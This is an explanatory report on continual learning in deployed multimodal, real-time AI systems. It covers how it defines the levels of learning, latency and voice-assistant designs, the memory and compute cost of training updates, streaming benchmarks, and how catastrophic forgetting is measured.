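# Continual learning in multimodal real-time AI systems under governance constraints

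## What it means for a deployed AI system to keep learning

Continual learning is a lasting change in how a deployed AI system behaves, caused by its own experience in use and ideally without loss of earlier skills. Researchers have studied it for decades, mostly in small models that learn one task after another. It now matters outside the laboratory because widely used assistants keep notes about their users, and at least one company retrains its coding model on users' reactions, sometimes several times a day.

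Continual learning becomes harder when the system is also multimodal and works in real time. A multimodal model processes more than one modality, or kind of input or output, such as text, speech, images, video or sensor readings. A real-time system's answer is useful only if it arrives before a deadline set by the situation. Law and regulation matter because confidence in such systems usually rests on tests before release, and a system that keeps changing may come to differ from the one that passed. Few if any public systems combine continual learning, several modalities and real-time operation, so most of the evidence comes from systems with only one or two of these features.

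### Weights, training and release

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences the next. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in early 2026, these numbers start random, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its inputs. One training step runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. If θ stands for all the weights and L(θ) for the error, the step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction that increases the error fastest, and the small number η scales the step.

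Developers usually train a general model on a very large body of data, then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. They save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, then test it and release it. After release, the weights of a typical chatbot stay fixed, and a user's praise for an answer does not change them. Such a model is called frozen. It can still give different replies to the same question without having learned anything, because the software picks each word at random according to probabilities the model calculates.

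A frozen model becomes outdated. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a released model as a snapshot of the world at the point of training. But freezing also protects the model. An article in Transformer points out that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that changed with every piece of feedback, and that even well-meaning users might erode its original training through catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data. The same article says developers must retrain a model on all the old data whenever they add something new. That seems too strong, since Bell and colleagues discuss continual pre-training, in which a developer resumes training an existing model on newer material.

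### How a multimodal model joins its inputs

A language model works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or fragment of a word. Photographs and heart-rate traces do not arrive in that form, so a common design uses three parts to handle them.

Each kind of input has its own encoder, a network that turns raw data into vectors that summarise the content. An image encoder might produce one vector for each small patch of a picture, and an audio encoder one for each short slice of sound. These vectors rarely match the ones that the language model uses for words, either in length or in meaning, so a connecting layer translates them. The language model then reads the translated vectors alongside ordinary words and calculates what should come next. For an image v and a question with word vectors w₁, …, wₘ, the language model receives the sequence

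C(E(v)), w₁, …, wₘ

where E is the image encoder and C the connecting layer. Speech and sensor readings enter the same sequence through encoders and connecting layers of their own. Some systems depart from this plan and train a single network on several modalities from the start, but the three-part version is the easiest one in which to see where learning could take place.

Each part has its own weights, so the effect of an update depends on which part it changes. Updating the audio encoder changes how the system represents an accent or an alarm tone in every task that involves sound. Updating the language model can change replies to any input. Updating only the layer that connects the two leaves both unchanged but may still make them work together less well.

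### Broad and narrow definitions

The older research tradition defines continual learning by the way data arrives. Bell and colleagues take up a widely used formulation in which data keeps arriving and the model has to absorb what is new without losing what it already knows. The model need not be in use while it learns. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) provides an industrial example, using Bosch data that covered 25 product configurations over five years. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse on older ones still in production, and keeping all the historical sensor data for repeated retraining was often infeasible. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included simple fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This is good evidence that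 the methods have practical value for sensor data, but it concerns a single narrow prediction task, and a factory could get the same benefit by having engineers update the model on a schedule.

A newer usage of "continual learning" covers only deployed systems. The 2026 position paper *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, applies the term to systems whose deployed instances learn over time from what happens to them. The definition applies to AI systems, meaning one or more models together with the interface and configuration around them, so a change in a chatbot's stored notes can count even if the model never changes. The newsletter Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses a similarly broad working definition that covers memory, an agent's revisions to its own instructions and changes to weights.

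Others reserve the term for changes to a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this with retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the input of an unchanged model. Someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that training has encoded in the weights.

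Writers on AI agents often use another definition, which separates whether a system learns from how well it learns. Under this definition, any system that undergoes persistent updates during deployment is a continual learner, but such systems vary in how constantly they update, how efficiently they gain useful knowledge and how much they forget. Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition includes no such scale of quality, so an assistant that fills its memory with useless notes meets it as fully as one that improves. Pacchiardi and colleagues also treat adaptation that vanishes at the end of a conversation as a full category of learning, whereas the other definition counts it to the extent that it lasts long enough to be useful.

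For questions of safety and law, the broad definition seems the better starting point. A patient who gets a worse answer is equally badly off whether a bad note or a bad weight caused it. The weights-only definition captures an important difference in how hard changes are to find and undo, but classifying changes by level preserves that information.

### Levels of learning and the system's state

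Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where adaptation is stored. A frozen system carries nothing over from one exchange to the next. In-context learning accumulates information in the context window (the input the model can process at one time) and loses it when the session ends. Storage-based learning adds an external store that the system can write to and consult in later sessions. Parameter-based learning changes the system's parameters, which include its weights and how its component models connect. A system can combine several of these.

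"Frozen" has a stricter meaning here than in "frozen model". A chatbot with a memory feature is not a frozen system, even if its model is frozen.

The formal picture starts from an internal state z, which stands for everything inside the system that can influence its next output. Write z(s,t) for the state after turn t of session s. The system receives an input x, produces an output y and may get some feedback r, such as a correction. An update rule, here called U, then gives the next state:

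z(s,t+1) = U(z(s,t), x, y, r)

The system draws its output for an input x from the probability distribution p(· | z, x), where the dot stands for all possible outputs and the bar means "given". When a system learns in this sense, the same x can lead to a different distribution because z has changed. In a frozen system, z stays at its starting value z(0,0), so the distribution depends only on x.

The levels correspond to different parts of z. Suppose z consists of the parameters θ, an external store m and the current context c. In-context learning lets only c change, and c is emptied when a new session begins. Storage-based learning lets m change as well, and parameter-based learning lets θ change. U need not be a training algorithm, since appending a sentence to a file counts as an update, as does a gradient step on billions of weights.

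Pacchiardi and colleagues also separate facts held in the state, such as a customer's billing record, from broader behavioural traits. They divide these traits into capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). A new fact may matter in only a few situations, but a change in a propensity, such as how readily the system refuses requests, can affect its behaviour in almost any situation.

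### An imaginary bedside assistant

A hypothetical assistant at a hospital bed illustrates the levels. It takes in speech from a microphone, video from a camera, and readings from heart-rate and blood-oxygen sensors, and it has access to the clinical notes. It answers the patient's questions and calls a nurse when something looks wrong. No hospital is known to use such a device, and the figures below are made up.

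A patient with chronic lung disease has an oxygen saturation of 90%. By default, the assistant treats this as low and calls the nurse with probability 0.9. The nurse tells it that the doctor has set a target of 88 to 92% for this patient and that 90% needs no call. The next reading is again 90%, so the relevant input is the same.

In a frozen system, what the nurse says has no effect, and the probability of a call stays at 0.9. With in-context learning, it might drop to 0.1 for the rest of the session and return to 0.9 when a new session starts. With storage-based learning, the assistant writes a note, and the probability stays low the next day if the software finds the note and the model applies it correctly. If the software files notes by bed number, the assistant may apply the same target to the next patient in that bed, for whom it could be dangerous.

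In parameter-based learning, a training step on the nurse's correction may make a call less likely for this patient, but it may do the same for others who resemble him in the data, including some who ought to have a higher target. It also leaves no entry to inspect. However, weights can hold information that is hard to put into a note, such as the sound of this patient's slurred speech or the difference on camera between reaching for a glass and trying to climb out of bed.

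| Level | During the session | After the session ends | At other beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing carries over between exchanges | Nothing | Nothing |
| In-context | The nurse's instruction and recent readings | Nothing | Nothing |
| Storage-based | A written note of the instruction | The note, if the software retrieves it | The note, if the beds share a store |
| Parameter-based | A shifted tendency to call or not to call | The same shift | The same shift, if the beds share a model |

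The last column depends on whether the system learns independently for each user or centrally for all of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat this choice as separate from the level, so both storage-based and parameter-based learning can work either way. A hospital could give each patient a separate adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the main model stays fixed, or it could pool all corrections into one shared model. With separate adapters, a mistake affects only one patient's assistant, but the hospital has many slightly different assistants to check.

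The example also shows a weakness in the scheme. Chat sessions begin and end, but a bedside sensor stream may run for a week, so engineers have to decide when the context resets. With a long enough context, "in-context" learning could outlast many patients' stays. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that systems without context windows may need a different set of levels.

### Cases close to the line

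A change to a deployed AI system counts as continual learning when it meets two conditions. It must persist in the system's state, so that it can affect later outputs, and it must come from the system's experience in use, without a person deciding on that particular change. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning initiated by a user, and new version releases, because neither meets the second condition. Neither involves continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. For example, a hospital is customising a product when it trains the assistant once on its own terminology before installing it. A developer that uses last year's conversations to help train next year's model is making a new version, even though users contributed to it.

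Retrieval from a fixed collection of documents meets neither condition. When the bedside assistant looks up a dosing guideline, the guideline enters the context for that answer, but the collection doesn't change. Memory files are different because the system writes to them. An assistant that records a user's preference and loads the record in later sessions is a storage-based learner. If the user types the same line into the same file, the effect on p(· | z, x) is the same, but the change is a deliberate setting. Many products could end up with both kinds of line in one file, and an auditor would then need to know whether the system or the user wrote each line.

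Pacchiardi and colleagues generally class retrieval as storage-based learning, but they treat an index that is updated over time as overlapping with the parameter-based level. Updating an index may or may not count as learning by the system, and looking at what drives the update helps show which. A librarian who uploads a revised guideline is maintaining a reference work. An assistant that files its own past cases and later retrieves them is learning through storage. If the software also retrains the component that ranks documents, using data on which ones clinicians opened, then its parameters are changing too.

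A model replaced every few hours is the hardest of these cases to classify. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding software company Cursor, describes a loop that turns users' reactions into new weights, tests the result and can release it as often as every five hours. Each checkpoint is frozen while people use it. Read literally, the exclusion of version releases would cover this loop, but the reason for the exclusion hardly applies, because the updates recur and recent experience drives each one. It is sensible to say that the service learns continually by updating its parameters in batches, although no individual checkpoint does. Testing between batches also lets the company reject a change before releasing it, which it could not do if the model altered its weights mid-conversation.

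Conversely, a system's weights can change without lasting effect. Transformer describes Titans, a Google research design in which a small memory module updates its own weights in real time when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. If an operator wiped the module after every session, it would have the same effect as in-context learning, even though training steps had taken place. If the operator kept the updated module, the learning would be parameter-based and lasting.

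Finally, behaviour can change without learning. If a hospital gives the assistant permission to page a doctor directly, the assistant can do something new, but not because of anything it experienced.

### What public products do now

In-context learning is standard in chatbots, and storage-based learning is common. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that OpenAI's ChatGPT retains details about its users and what they look up, and that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code keeps notes on users' preferences and feedback. In early 2026, the publication Transformer described such features as using a separate database that the model can consult while its weights stay frozen. Around the same time, the legal and policy publication Lawfare wrote that frontier models did not yet have continual learning, by which it meant a model updating its encoded information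 through use.

This still appears to be true in early December 2026. Autumn coverage contains no announcement of a general-purpose frontier model whose weights change through everyday use. A direct statement from the developers would be stronger evidence, since companies don't have to announce how they train their models.

Frontier models have become better at learning from practice. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou's report for the research group Epoch AI, finds that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Models can improve in this way without new weights, because a long context or a set of notes could carry the lessons from one game to the next. The finding weakens the assumption that a system with frozen weights can learn only trivial things after release.

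Several start-ups want to go further. On 16 November, Wheatley (2026) reported Noeri's funding in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*. Noeri's website, *The plural of intelligence*, promises specialised AIs that keep learning from a customer's real work and refine their own skills and tools. These are a seller's claims, and an AI can refine tools or stored skills without changing its weights. Another start-up's founders want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, according to *Memory and Continual Learning*, a page about the company, Engram, by Sequoia Capital, one of Engram's investors. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* records that Engram's work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in late August 2026.

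Parameter-based learning is better established in narrower products, such as Cursor's coding model. Transformer tentatively offers social media feeds, which adjust to users' interests in real time, as a looser example. In industrial inspection, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reported in June that MVTec Software had developed a continual-learning feature for adapting image recognition to changing production environments. If an engineer starts each round of training, that feature is continual in the older research sense but falls outside Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition. Cursor's model works on code and MVTec's on images, a much narrower range of data than the speech, video, sensor readings and clinical text that the imaginary bedside assistant would have to handle together.

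## What real-time operation demands and where learning can fit

A system operates in real time if it meets its deadline, even if it is slow. A ten-second delay is acceptable for a weather forecast but far too long for a warning that a patient is about to fall. The requirement is L ≤ D, where L is the delay before the system delivers a response and D is the time within which that response is useful. Because L varies from one response to the next, the relevant measure is how often it exceeds D. A voice system that usually replies in 0.3 seconds but freezes for three seconds every minute has a low average delay but still fails its users.

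Deadlines differ widely between tasks. Chatterjee, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video*, asked people to mark when a response to an event in a video would still be acceptable. The margin was about 2.5 seconds either way for answering a question, but only half a second for an unrequested danger warning. These margins come from eight annotations per task, which the team selected for close agreement, so they probably understate how much people differ.

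Three other terms are often used in place of "real time", but they mean different things. A streaming system processes its input piece by piece as it arrives, and it can still fall behind. Engineers measure this with the real-time factor, the processing time divided by the duration of the input. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this factor for an openly available 9-billion-parameter model that takes in video and sound while it speaks. Compressed to 4 bits per weight and running on standard PyTorch software, the model had a factor of 1.26 on a consumer graphics card, so each minute of input took about 76 seconds to process and put the system another 16 seconds behind. With the team's own software, the factor on the same card fell to 0.21, which is fast enough for the model to run in real time.

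Low latency means a short delay, whatever the deadline. Full-duplex means receiving input and producing output at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* traces the term to telecommunications. A full-duplex system can still react slowly if it updates its view of the world only once a second.

### Cascaded, turn-based and full-duplex designs

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three successive designs for voice assistants, using the company's own products as examples. The first, the original ChatGPT Voice, was a cascade of three models. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Each model added delay, and the language model received only a transcript, which left out tone of voice and pacing.

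Advanced Voice Mode, the successor, processed and generated audio within a single model. That removed two handovers, but the conversation still went in turns. A small, separate turn detector monitored the audio for silence to determine whether the user had finished. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026), Uberti and Malkani, two OpenAI engineers, explain that this limited the whole system because the much larger model could not start work until the detector fired. If it fired too early, the system cut the user off, and if it fired too late, the reply felt sluggish.

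GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, has no turn detector in its audio path. Its voice model takes in sound continuously while producing its own, and many times a second it chooses an action such as speaking, staying silent, interrupting or calling a tool. The system therefore has a deadline for every slice of audio instead of one per turn. Uberti and Malkani describe its capacity as the number of simultaneous sessions it can sustain "while keeping every frame on schedule". After they rewrote the software that moves the audio, the 95th percentile for smooth frame delivery matched the old system's median.

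A language model reads a single sequence, so a full-duplex model needs a way to interleave what it receives with what it produces. Cui and colleagues divide time into short windows. For window k, the sequence gains the group

g(k) = [v(k); a(k); o(k)]

where v(k) holds the new visual tokens, a(k) the new audio tokens and o(k) the output. (A token is one unit in the sequence, such as a fragment of a word.) If the model should stay quiet, o(k) contains only a token that means "listen". Shorter windows let the model react sooner, but they leave it less to go on in each one. With one-second windows the model scored 0.65 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With windows of 0.2 seconds it scored 0.45, and with 0.1 seconds 0.32.

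Short windows may not inherently cause such a loss. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* presents a model trained from scratch to alternate between 200 milliseconds of input and 200 milliseconds of output, across audio, video and text. The company previewed it in May 2026, with competitive scores on tests of instruction following. The model is also far larger, with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at each step.

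### What the latency figures cover

On a benchmark of spoken turn-taking, Thinking Machines Lab measured a delay of 0.40 seconds between the user's turn and its model's. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 0.57 seconds in its fastest setting, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.0 took 1.18. The lab made these comparisons itself, before OpenAI launched GPT-Live, which followed GPT-Realtime-2.0. OpenAI gave no delay in milliseconds at the launch, and its engineers speak only of sub-second responsiveness.

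Wan-Streamer, from Alibaba, goes further and answers with synchronised video of a talking character. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Video = World + Event Stream* that version 0.3 works in units of 160 milliseconds and has a model-side delay of about 200 milliseconds. The total of about 550 milliseconds includes 350 for the network, which is assumed rather than measured. The delay is also counted only from when a complete unit of input has reached the model, so a sound at the start of a unit may already have waited up to 160 milliseconds.

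These figures can't be ranked against one another because public systems report different endpoints, such as the first packet of speech, the first video frame and the response time of the whole product (*Wan-Streamer v0.2*, 2026). *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026) argues for measuring from the user's latest signal to the first response the user can perceive. That is the right choice for a deadline because the user experiences the whole delay.

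### A fast model in front and a slower one behind

Larger models and longer reasoning usually give better answers, but they take too long for a live conversation. Thinking Machines Lab says its larger models are still too slow to serve in real time. Both it and OpenAI therefore split the work between two models. A fast model handles the conversation and passes anything that needs search, tools or extended reasoning to a slower model, which works in the background while the conversation continues.

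The fast model hands the whole conversation to the background model, since a question alone might make no sense. When results come back, the fast model works them into the conversation at a suitable moment. On a test of reasoning over spoken questions, the Thinking Machines model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with its background model.

Uberti and Malkani explain that audio travels on its own path and delegated work runs separately, so a slow search delays its own result without interrupting speech. The delegated work still has a deadline, though a looser one, because the voice model can fill a short wait but "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". OpenAI therefore loads the conversation into the background model at the start of each session, before any request arrives, and tunes the model's reasoning effort and output length for speed.

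### Four places for an update

Learning adds work to a system that already has to meet a deadline, so the timing of each update matters. The first option is to learn within the response deadline. In-context learning does this with almost no extra computation, because the model has to process the new input anyway. For example, the nurse's instruction to the imaginary bedside assistant can affect its next answer.

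The context fills up quickly, though. MiniCPM-o 4.5 uses 10 tokens for each second of sound and 64 for each small image, so at one image per second, a bedside camera and microphone would generate about 6.4 million tokens a day. GPT-Live handles long calls by compacting the context, but compacting could lose the nurse's instruction unless the assistant had also written it down.

Pauses within a session offer a second opportunity. In the videos that Chatterjee and colleagues assembled, about 60% of the running time had no active query. Their software uses this "dead-time" to summarise recent events and update a memory. Each summary takes about 0.3 seconds, and the system drops no incoming frames at two frames per second. The summaries raised its score for detecting the start and end of actions only slightly, from 21.9 to 22.6 out of 100, while total response time rose from 0.46 to 0.51 seconds.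 A monitor that has to notice danger without being asked has less idle time than a system that waits for questions, so it would have to interrupt its memory work as soon as something happened.

The third opportunity comes between sessions, when no user is waiting. A system can then tidy its notes or train a small adapter on the day's corrections. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the model stays frozen and the software around it changes through a cycle of proposing, evaluating and committing. In its experiments, using strong models to propose changes was more efficient than running them all the time. This suggests that the slow half of a split system could revise the fast half's instructions after a call has ended.

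Finally, developers can train offline on data pooled from many users, as Cursor does for its coding model. This leaves time for testing, and one user's odd behaviour carries less weight in a large pool. However, a user who corrects the model may not benefit until the next release.

A real-time system could in principle switch to new weights in the middle of a call, despite its live deadline. When GPT-Live moves a conversation to another copy of its model, the system prepares the new copy alongside the old one, loads the conversation into it, runs both in parallel and then switches. Uberti and Malkani use this procedure for changes in demand and for compaction. If the new copy had updated weights, it would have to reprocess the conversation, because the stored intermediate results were computed with the old ones. The heavy computation would happen off the live path. It would be harder to establish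 within minutes that the updated copy was safe to use.

### The cost of a training step

The memory use of a 9-billion-parameter model such as MiniCPM-o 4.5 shows why training rarely shares a processor with live inference (running the model to get answers). The weights occupy 18 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Cui and colleagues measured 19 GB in use, or 11 GB with the weights compressed to 4 bits each.

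For every weight, training also stores a gradient and, with the widely used Adam optimiser, two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares. Many set-ups add a more precise copy of the weights so that small changes aren't lost to rounding. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Raschka puts the weights at 14 GB and the two averages at 56 GB, with gradients and the optional copy adding tens of gigabytes more. Counting 2 bytes each for weights and gradients, 4 for the precise copy and 8 for the averages gives 16 bytes per parameter, or 144 GB for the 9-billion-parameter model.

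An adapter lowers the total because the original weights stay fixed and need no gradients or averages. The common method, LoRA, learns a correction to a d_out × d_in weight matrix from two thin matrices. Together these hold r(d_in + d_out) values, where r is a small number called the rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 values instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. The last column below assumes an adapter of 90 million weights, 1% of the model.

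| Held in memory | Inference | Full training | Adapter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 18 GB | 18 GB | 18 GB |
| Adapter weights | – | – | 0.18 GB |
| Gradients | – | 18 GB | 0.18 GB |
| Precise copy of trained weights | – | 36 GB | 0.36 GB |
| Two running averages | – | 72 GB | 0.72 GB |
| Total before activations | 18 GB | 144 GB | 19.4 GB |

A training step stores intermediate results, called activations, during the forward pass and uses them again in the backward pass. They grow with the length of the input, so long stretches of video take a lot of memory to train on. For the Thinking Machines model, the same 16 bytes per parameter would come to about 4.4 terabytes. The model saves computation by using only 12 billion parameters at each step, but full training still has to hold all 276 billion in memory.

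Computation follows a similar pattern. A forward pass, which turns an input into an output, takes roughly 2N arithmetic operations per token for a model with N parameters. The backward pass takes about 4N, half to carry the error back through the layers and half to calculate a gradient for each weight. A full training step takes about 6N, three times as much as the forward pass alone. Adapter training skips nearly all of the weight-gradient calculations, so it takes about 4N, or two-thirds as much as full training. This agrees with the figure of about 67% in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, which reports research from Thinking Machines Lab. That research also found that a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning.

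These ratios give a rough estimate of whether a system can keep up with a live stream while training on it. MiniCPM-o 4.5, uncompressed and running on the team's own software, had a real-time factor of 0.27 on the consumer card. If training on each second of input takes three times as long as inference, it adds 0.81 seconds, for a total of 1.08, and the system slowly falls behind. Training an adapter instead adds 0.54 seconds, for a total of 0.81, so the system keeps up on average, with about a fifth of each second to spare.

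The estimate could be too high, because training handles many tokens at once and may use the processor more efficiently than live generation does. It could also be too low, because a model seldom learns much from one pass over one example, and the estimate leaves out testing. Averages are also a poor guide to whether a system will meet its deadlines. When OpenAI ran GPT-Live silently on real traffic, a supporting component reached its limit earlier than expected from load tests, requests piled up and delays compounded. Training on the same machine would create a similar risk, so it is safer to use a separate processor.

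### What streaming benchmarks measure

Older tests of video models often pause the recording, ask a question and wait for the answer. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this is a poor measure of how models perform in live use. On the real-time part of one popular benchmark, an ordinary model given only the last four frames scored 82.3%, while the best of the open streaming models they compared scored 71.3%.

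Their replacement, SPOT-Bench, runs 940 videos without pauses and counts every output. Its six tasks range from detecting the moment an action begins to warning a blind person about a hazard. A model earns credit for a correct response at about the right time and loses credit for missed or superfluous responses. The best score was 11.7 out of 100, from an ordinary model inside the team's control software. The best model built for live interaction scored 9.7. Ordinary models detected many events but kept repeating themselves, and training them to stay silent made them miss more. SPOT-Bench measures whether a response falls at the right point in the video but not how long the computer took to produce it, so a model could score well and still miss a real deadline.

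*OmniInteract* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to live conditions by playing 250 recordings through each model's own real-time interface, with the user's questions on the soundtrack. The recordings contain 1,430 occasions for a response, each with a trigger, a time window and a target answer. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines correctness with timing. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored highest, at 0.368. When one instruction called for a series of responses, as in guiding someone through a task, no model exceeded 0.052.

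The failures varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Live scored highest on direct questions, but when a second question interrupted the first, it failed to return to the first in 119 of 120 cases. MiniCPM-o 4.5 returned more often, but when a new question or event superseded its answer, it typically kept talking for about ten seconds. Its score for mathematical answer quality fell from 0.68 offline to 0.35 live. Time pressure probably explains part of that drop, but the offline version also received the entire recording before answering. Lu and colleagues tested four models, which did not include GPT-Live or the Thinking Machines model, so the scores may understate what the newest systems can do.

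Neither benchmark tests learning across sessions. Returning to an interrupted question requires a system to hold information for a minute or two, which is in-context learning at most. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the physical world, evidence of continual learning requires testing the same evolving system, rather than separately adapted copies, on successive tasks and then retesting its earlier abilities. Researchers could adapt SPOT-Bench for such a test by letting a system keep its memory from one video to the next, correcting its mistakes along the way, and then repeating the first videos alongside similar new ones.

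### When the background model is replaced

At launch, GPT-Live passed harder questions to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI promised to "continuously update" the background model as it released new ones. By September, OpenAI offered outside developers the same voice model with either GPT-6 Astra or another company's model behind it (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Replacing the background model may change the answer a user gets to the same spoken question, even though the voice model's weights stay the same.

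This is not continual learning under either the broad definition of Pacchiardi and colleagues or the weights-only definition of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The developer decided on the change to the system's state, and nothing the system experienced in use caused it. If the software learned from users' reactions which of several background models to consult, it would meet the broad definition, because use would have caused a lasting change even with every model frozen.

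Replacing the background model can still disrupt a system that worked well. A better model that reasons for longer may answer after the conversation has moved on, and a wordier one may return more than the voice model can fit into a spoken reply. A developer who tests the new model only on written questions would miss both problems.

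## How new learning damages old skills across text, speech, images and sensors

An update can fit within a system's schedule and still cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the system becomes much worse at something it used to do well. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, describe fine-tuning a general chatbot on mathematics, which may improve its mathematics but weaken other abilities. The losses build up when a developer trains the model on one task after another.

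Users can mistake two other problems for forgetting. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn. Outdated knowledge is knowledge that the weights still hold but that is no longer true. Suppose engineers train the imaginary bedside assistant to use a new camera. If it then stops understanding a patient's slurred speech, it has forgotten. If it can't learn to use the camera despite plenty of examples, it has lost plasticity. If it still recommends a dose that the hospital has withdrawn, its knowledge is out of date.

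Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Keeping weights fixed prevents forgetting, but it also makes the model less able to learn and keeps outdated facts in place. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (*MLLM-CL*, 2025) observed loss of plasticity when they trained an image-and-text model on five subjects in turn. After learning about driving, the model learned science less well than it would have if it had started fresh. Longer training narrowed the gap but did not close it.

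Most experiments on forgetting in multimodal models train offline on images and text, so they provide little direct evidence about forgetting in speech or under real-time deadlines.

### Why shared weights cause forgetting

Even a network with two weights can lose an old skill when it learns a new one. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights equal 1. The old task consists of one example, with input (1, 1) and correct answer 2, which the network gets right. The new task has input (1, 0) and correct answer 3, but the network gives 1. Gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because the second input is zero. The network now solves the new task, but its answer to the old one has risen from 2 to 4.

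Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity. Training missed that solution because the old example no longer contributed to the error.

The same thing happens in a large layer with weight matrix W. A training step on one new input x_new changes W by −η δ x_newᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output and η is the step size. The layer's output for an old input x_old therefore changes by

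−η δ (x_new · x_old)

The product in brackets is zero if the two inputs share no features, and it grows as they share more. Large models reuse features for many tasks, so some overlap is almost inevitable. An update can weaken a model's safety training in the same way.

### Where a multimodal model forgets

In a model with separate encoders, a connecting layer and a language model, forgetting can start in any of the three. *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked how far the weights moved as a model learned a series of image-and-text tasks. On some tasks the language model changed more, and on others the vision encoder did. The most sensitive layers also differed between tasks, so engineers can't rely on protecting one fixed part of the model to prevent forgetting.

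The connecting layer is small, but every image passes through it. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) lets this layer keep learning across eight tasks but restricts how it can change. Removing the restriction lowered final accuracy on recognising objects in ImageNet photographs from 94.2% to 83.6%, although it slightly raised accuracy on one set of general questions about images. *LLaVAFlow* (2026) argues that many existing remedies focus on weight updates and overlook this loss of alignment between modalities.

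Some apparent forgetting in the language model is only a change in how the model answers. *CRAM* (2026) identifies differing instruction formats as a primary cause of forgetting when tasks share weights, whereas visual skills partly carry over between tasks. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarises SEFE, a method that separates superficial forgetting of an answer style from essential forgetting of an ability.

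A very low score may reflect a failure to answer in the required form as well as lost knowledge. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a model that learned all five subjects through one shared adapter scored 0.8% on driving questions, compared with 15.6% before any of this training. Some of the models they tested answered with options that the question did not contain. Such a model may still recognise a parked trailer but no longer answer in the required form.

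However, changing the output format would not repair every loss. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, summarises an October 2025 seminar of 23 researchers. One participant, Gido van de Ven, reported that forgetting in a network's internal representations can look small in absolute terms, but relative to what the network had learned from the task, it tends to be just as catastrophic as forgetting in the output.

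Speech appears less often in this research. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (Cholakkal, 2026) extends a text search model to speech, other audio, images, video and illustrated documents. The model turns each item into a vector so that software can find items with similar meanings. Training moves the vector for each recording or picture towards the one that the unchanged text model gives its written caption. Training updates only the connecting layers and adapters on the media encoders, so the text weights stay identical and text search can't get worse. This guarantee covers only text, and a later update to the speech encoder could still damage speech search.

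### How researchers measure forgetting

Let a(t,k) be the accuracy on task k after training on task t. In the following made-up example, a model learns to handle speech, then images, then sensor readings.

| After training on | Speech | Images | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 90 | – | – |
| Images | 70 | 85 | – |
| Sensors | 60 | 75 | 88 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (60 + 75 + 88)/3 = 74.3. Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the model learned it. For T tasks,

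BWT = [1/(T−1)] Σ [a(T,k) − a(k,k)], summed over k = 1, …, T−1

In this example, backward transfer is [(60 − 90) + (75 − 85)]/2 = −20. A negative value indicates forgetting, and a positive value means later learning helped with earlier tasks. Guo and colleagues also give a forgetting measure that starts from the best earlier score instead of the first. That measure is 20 here. If the image training had raised speech to 94 before it fell, forgetting would be 22, while backward transfer would still be −20.

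Neither kind of measure is enough alone. A frozen model has a backward transfer of zero because nothing changes, so a system that looks stable may have stopped adapting. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends reporting retention and new learning separately. In the table, the model's scores just after learning each task averaged 87.7. Forgetting then lowered that average by two-thirds of 20 points, or 13.3, to the final 74.3.

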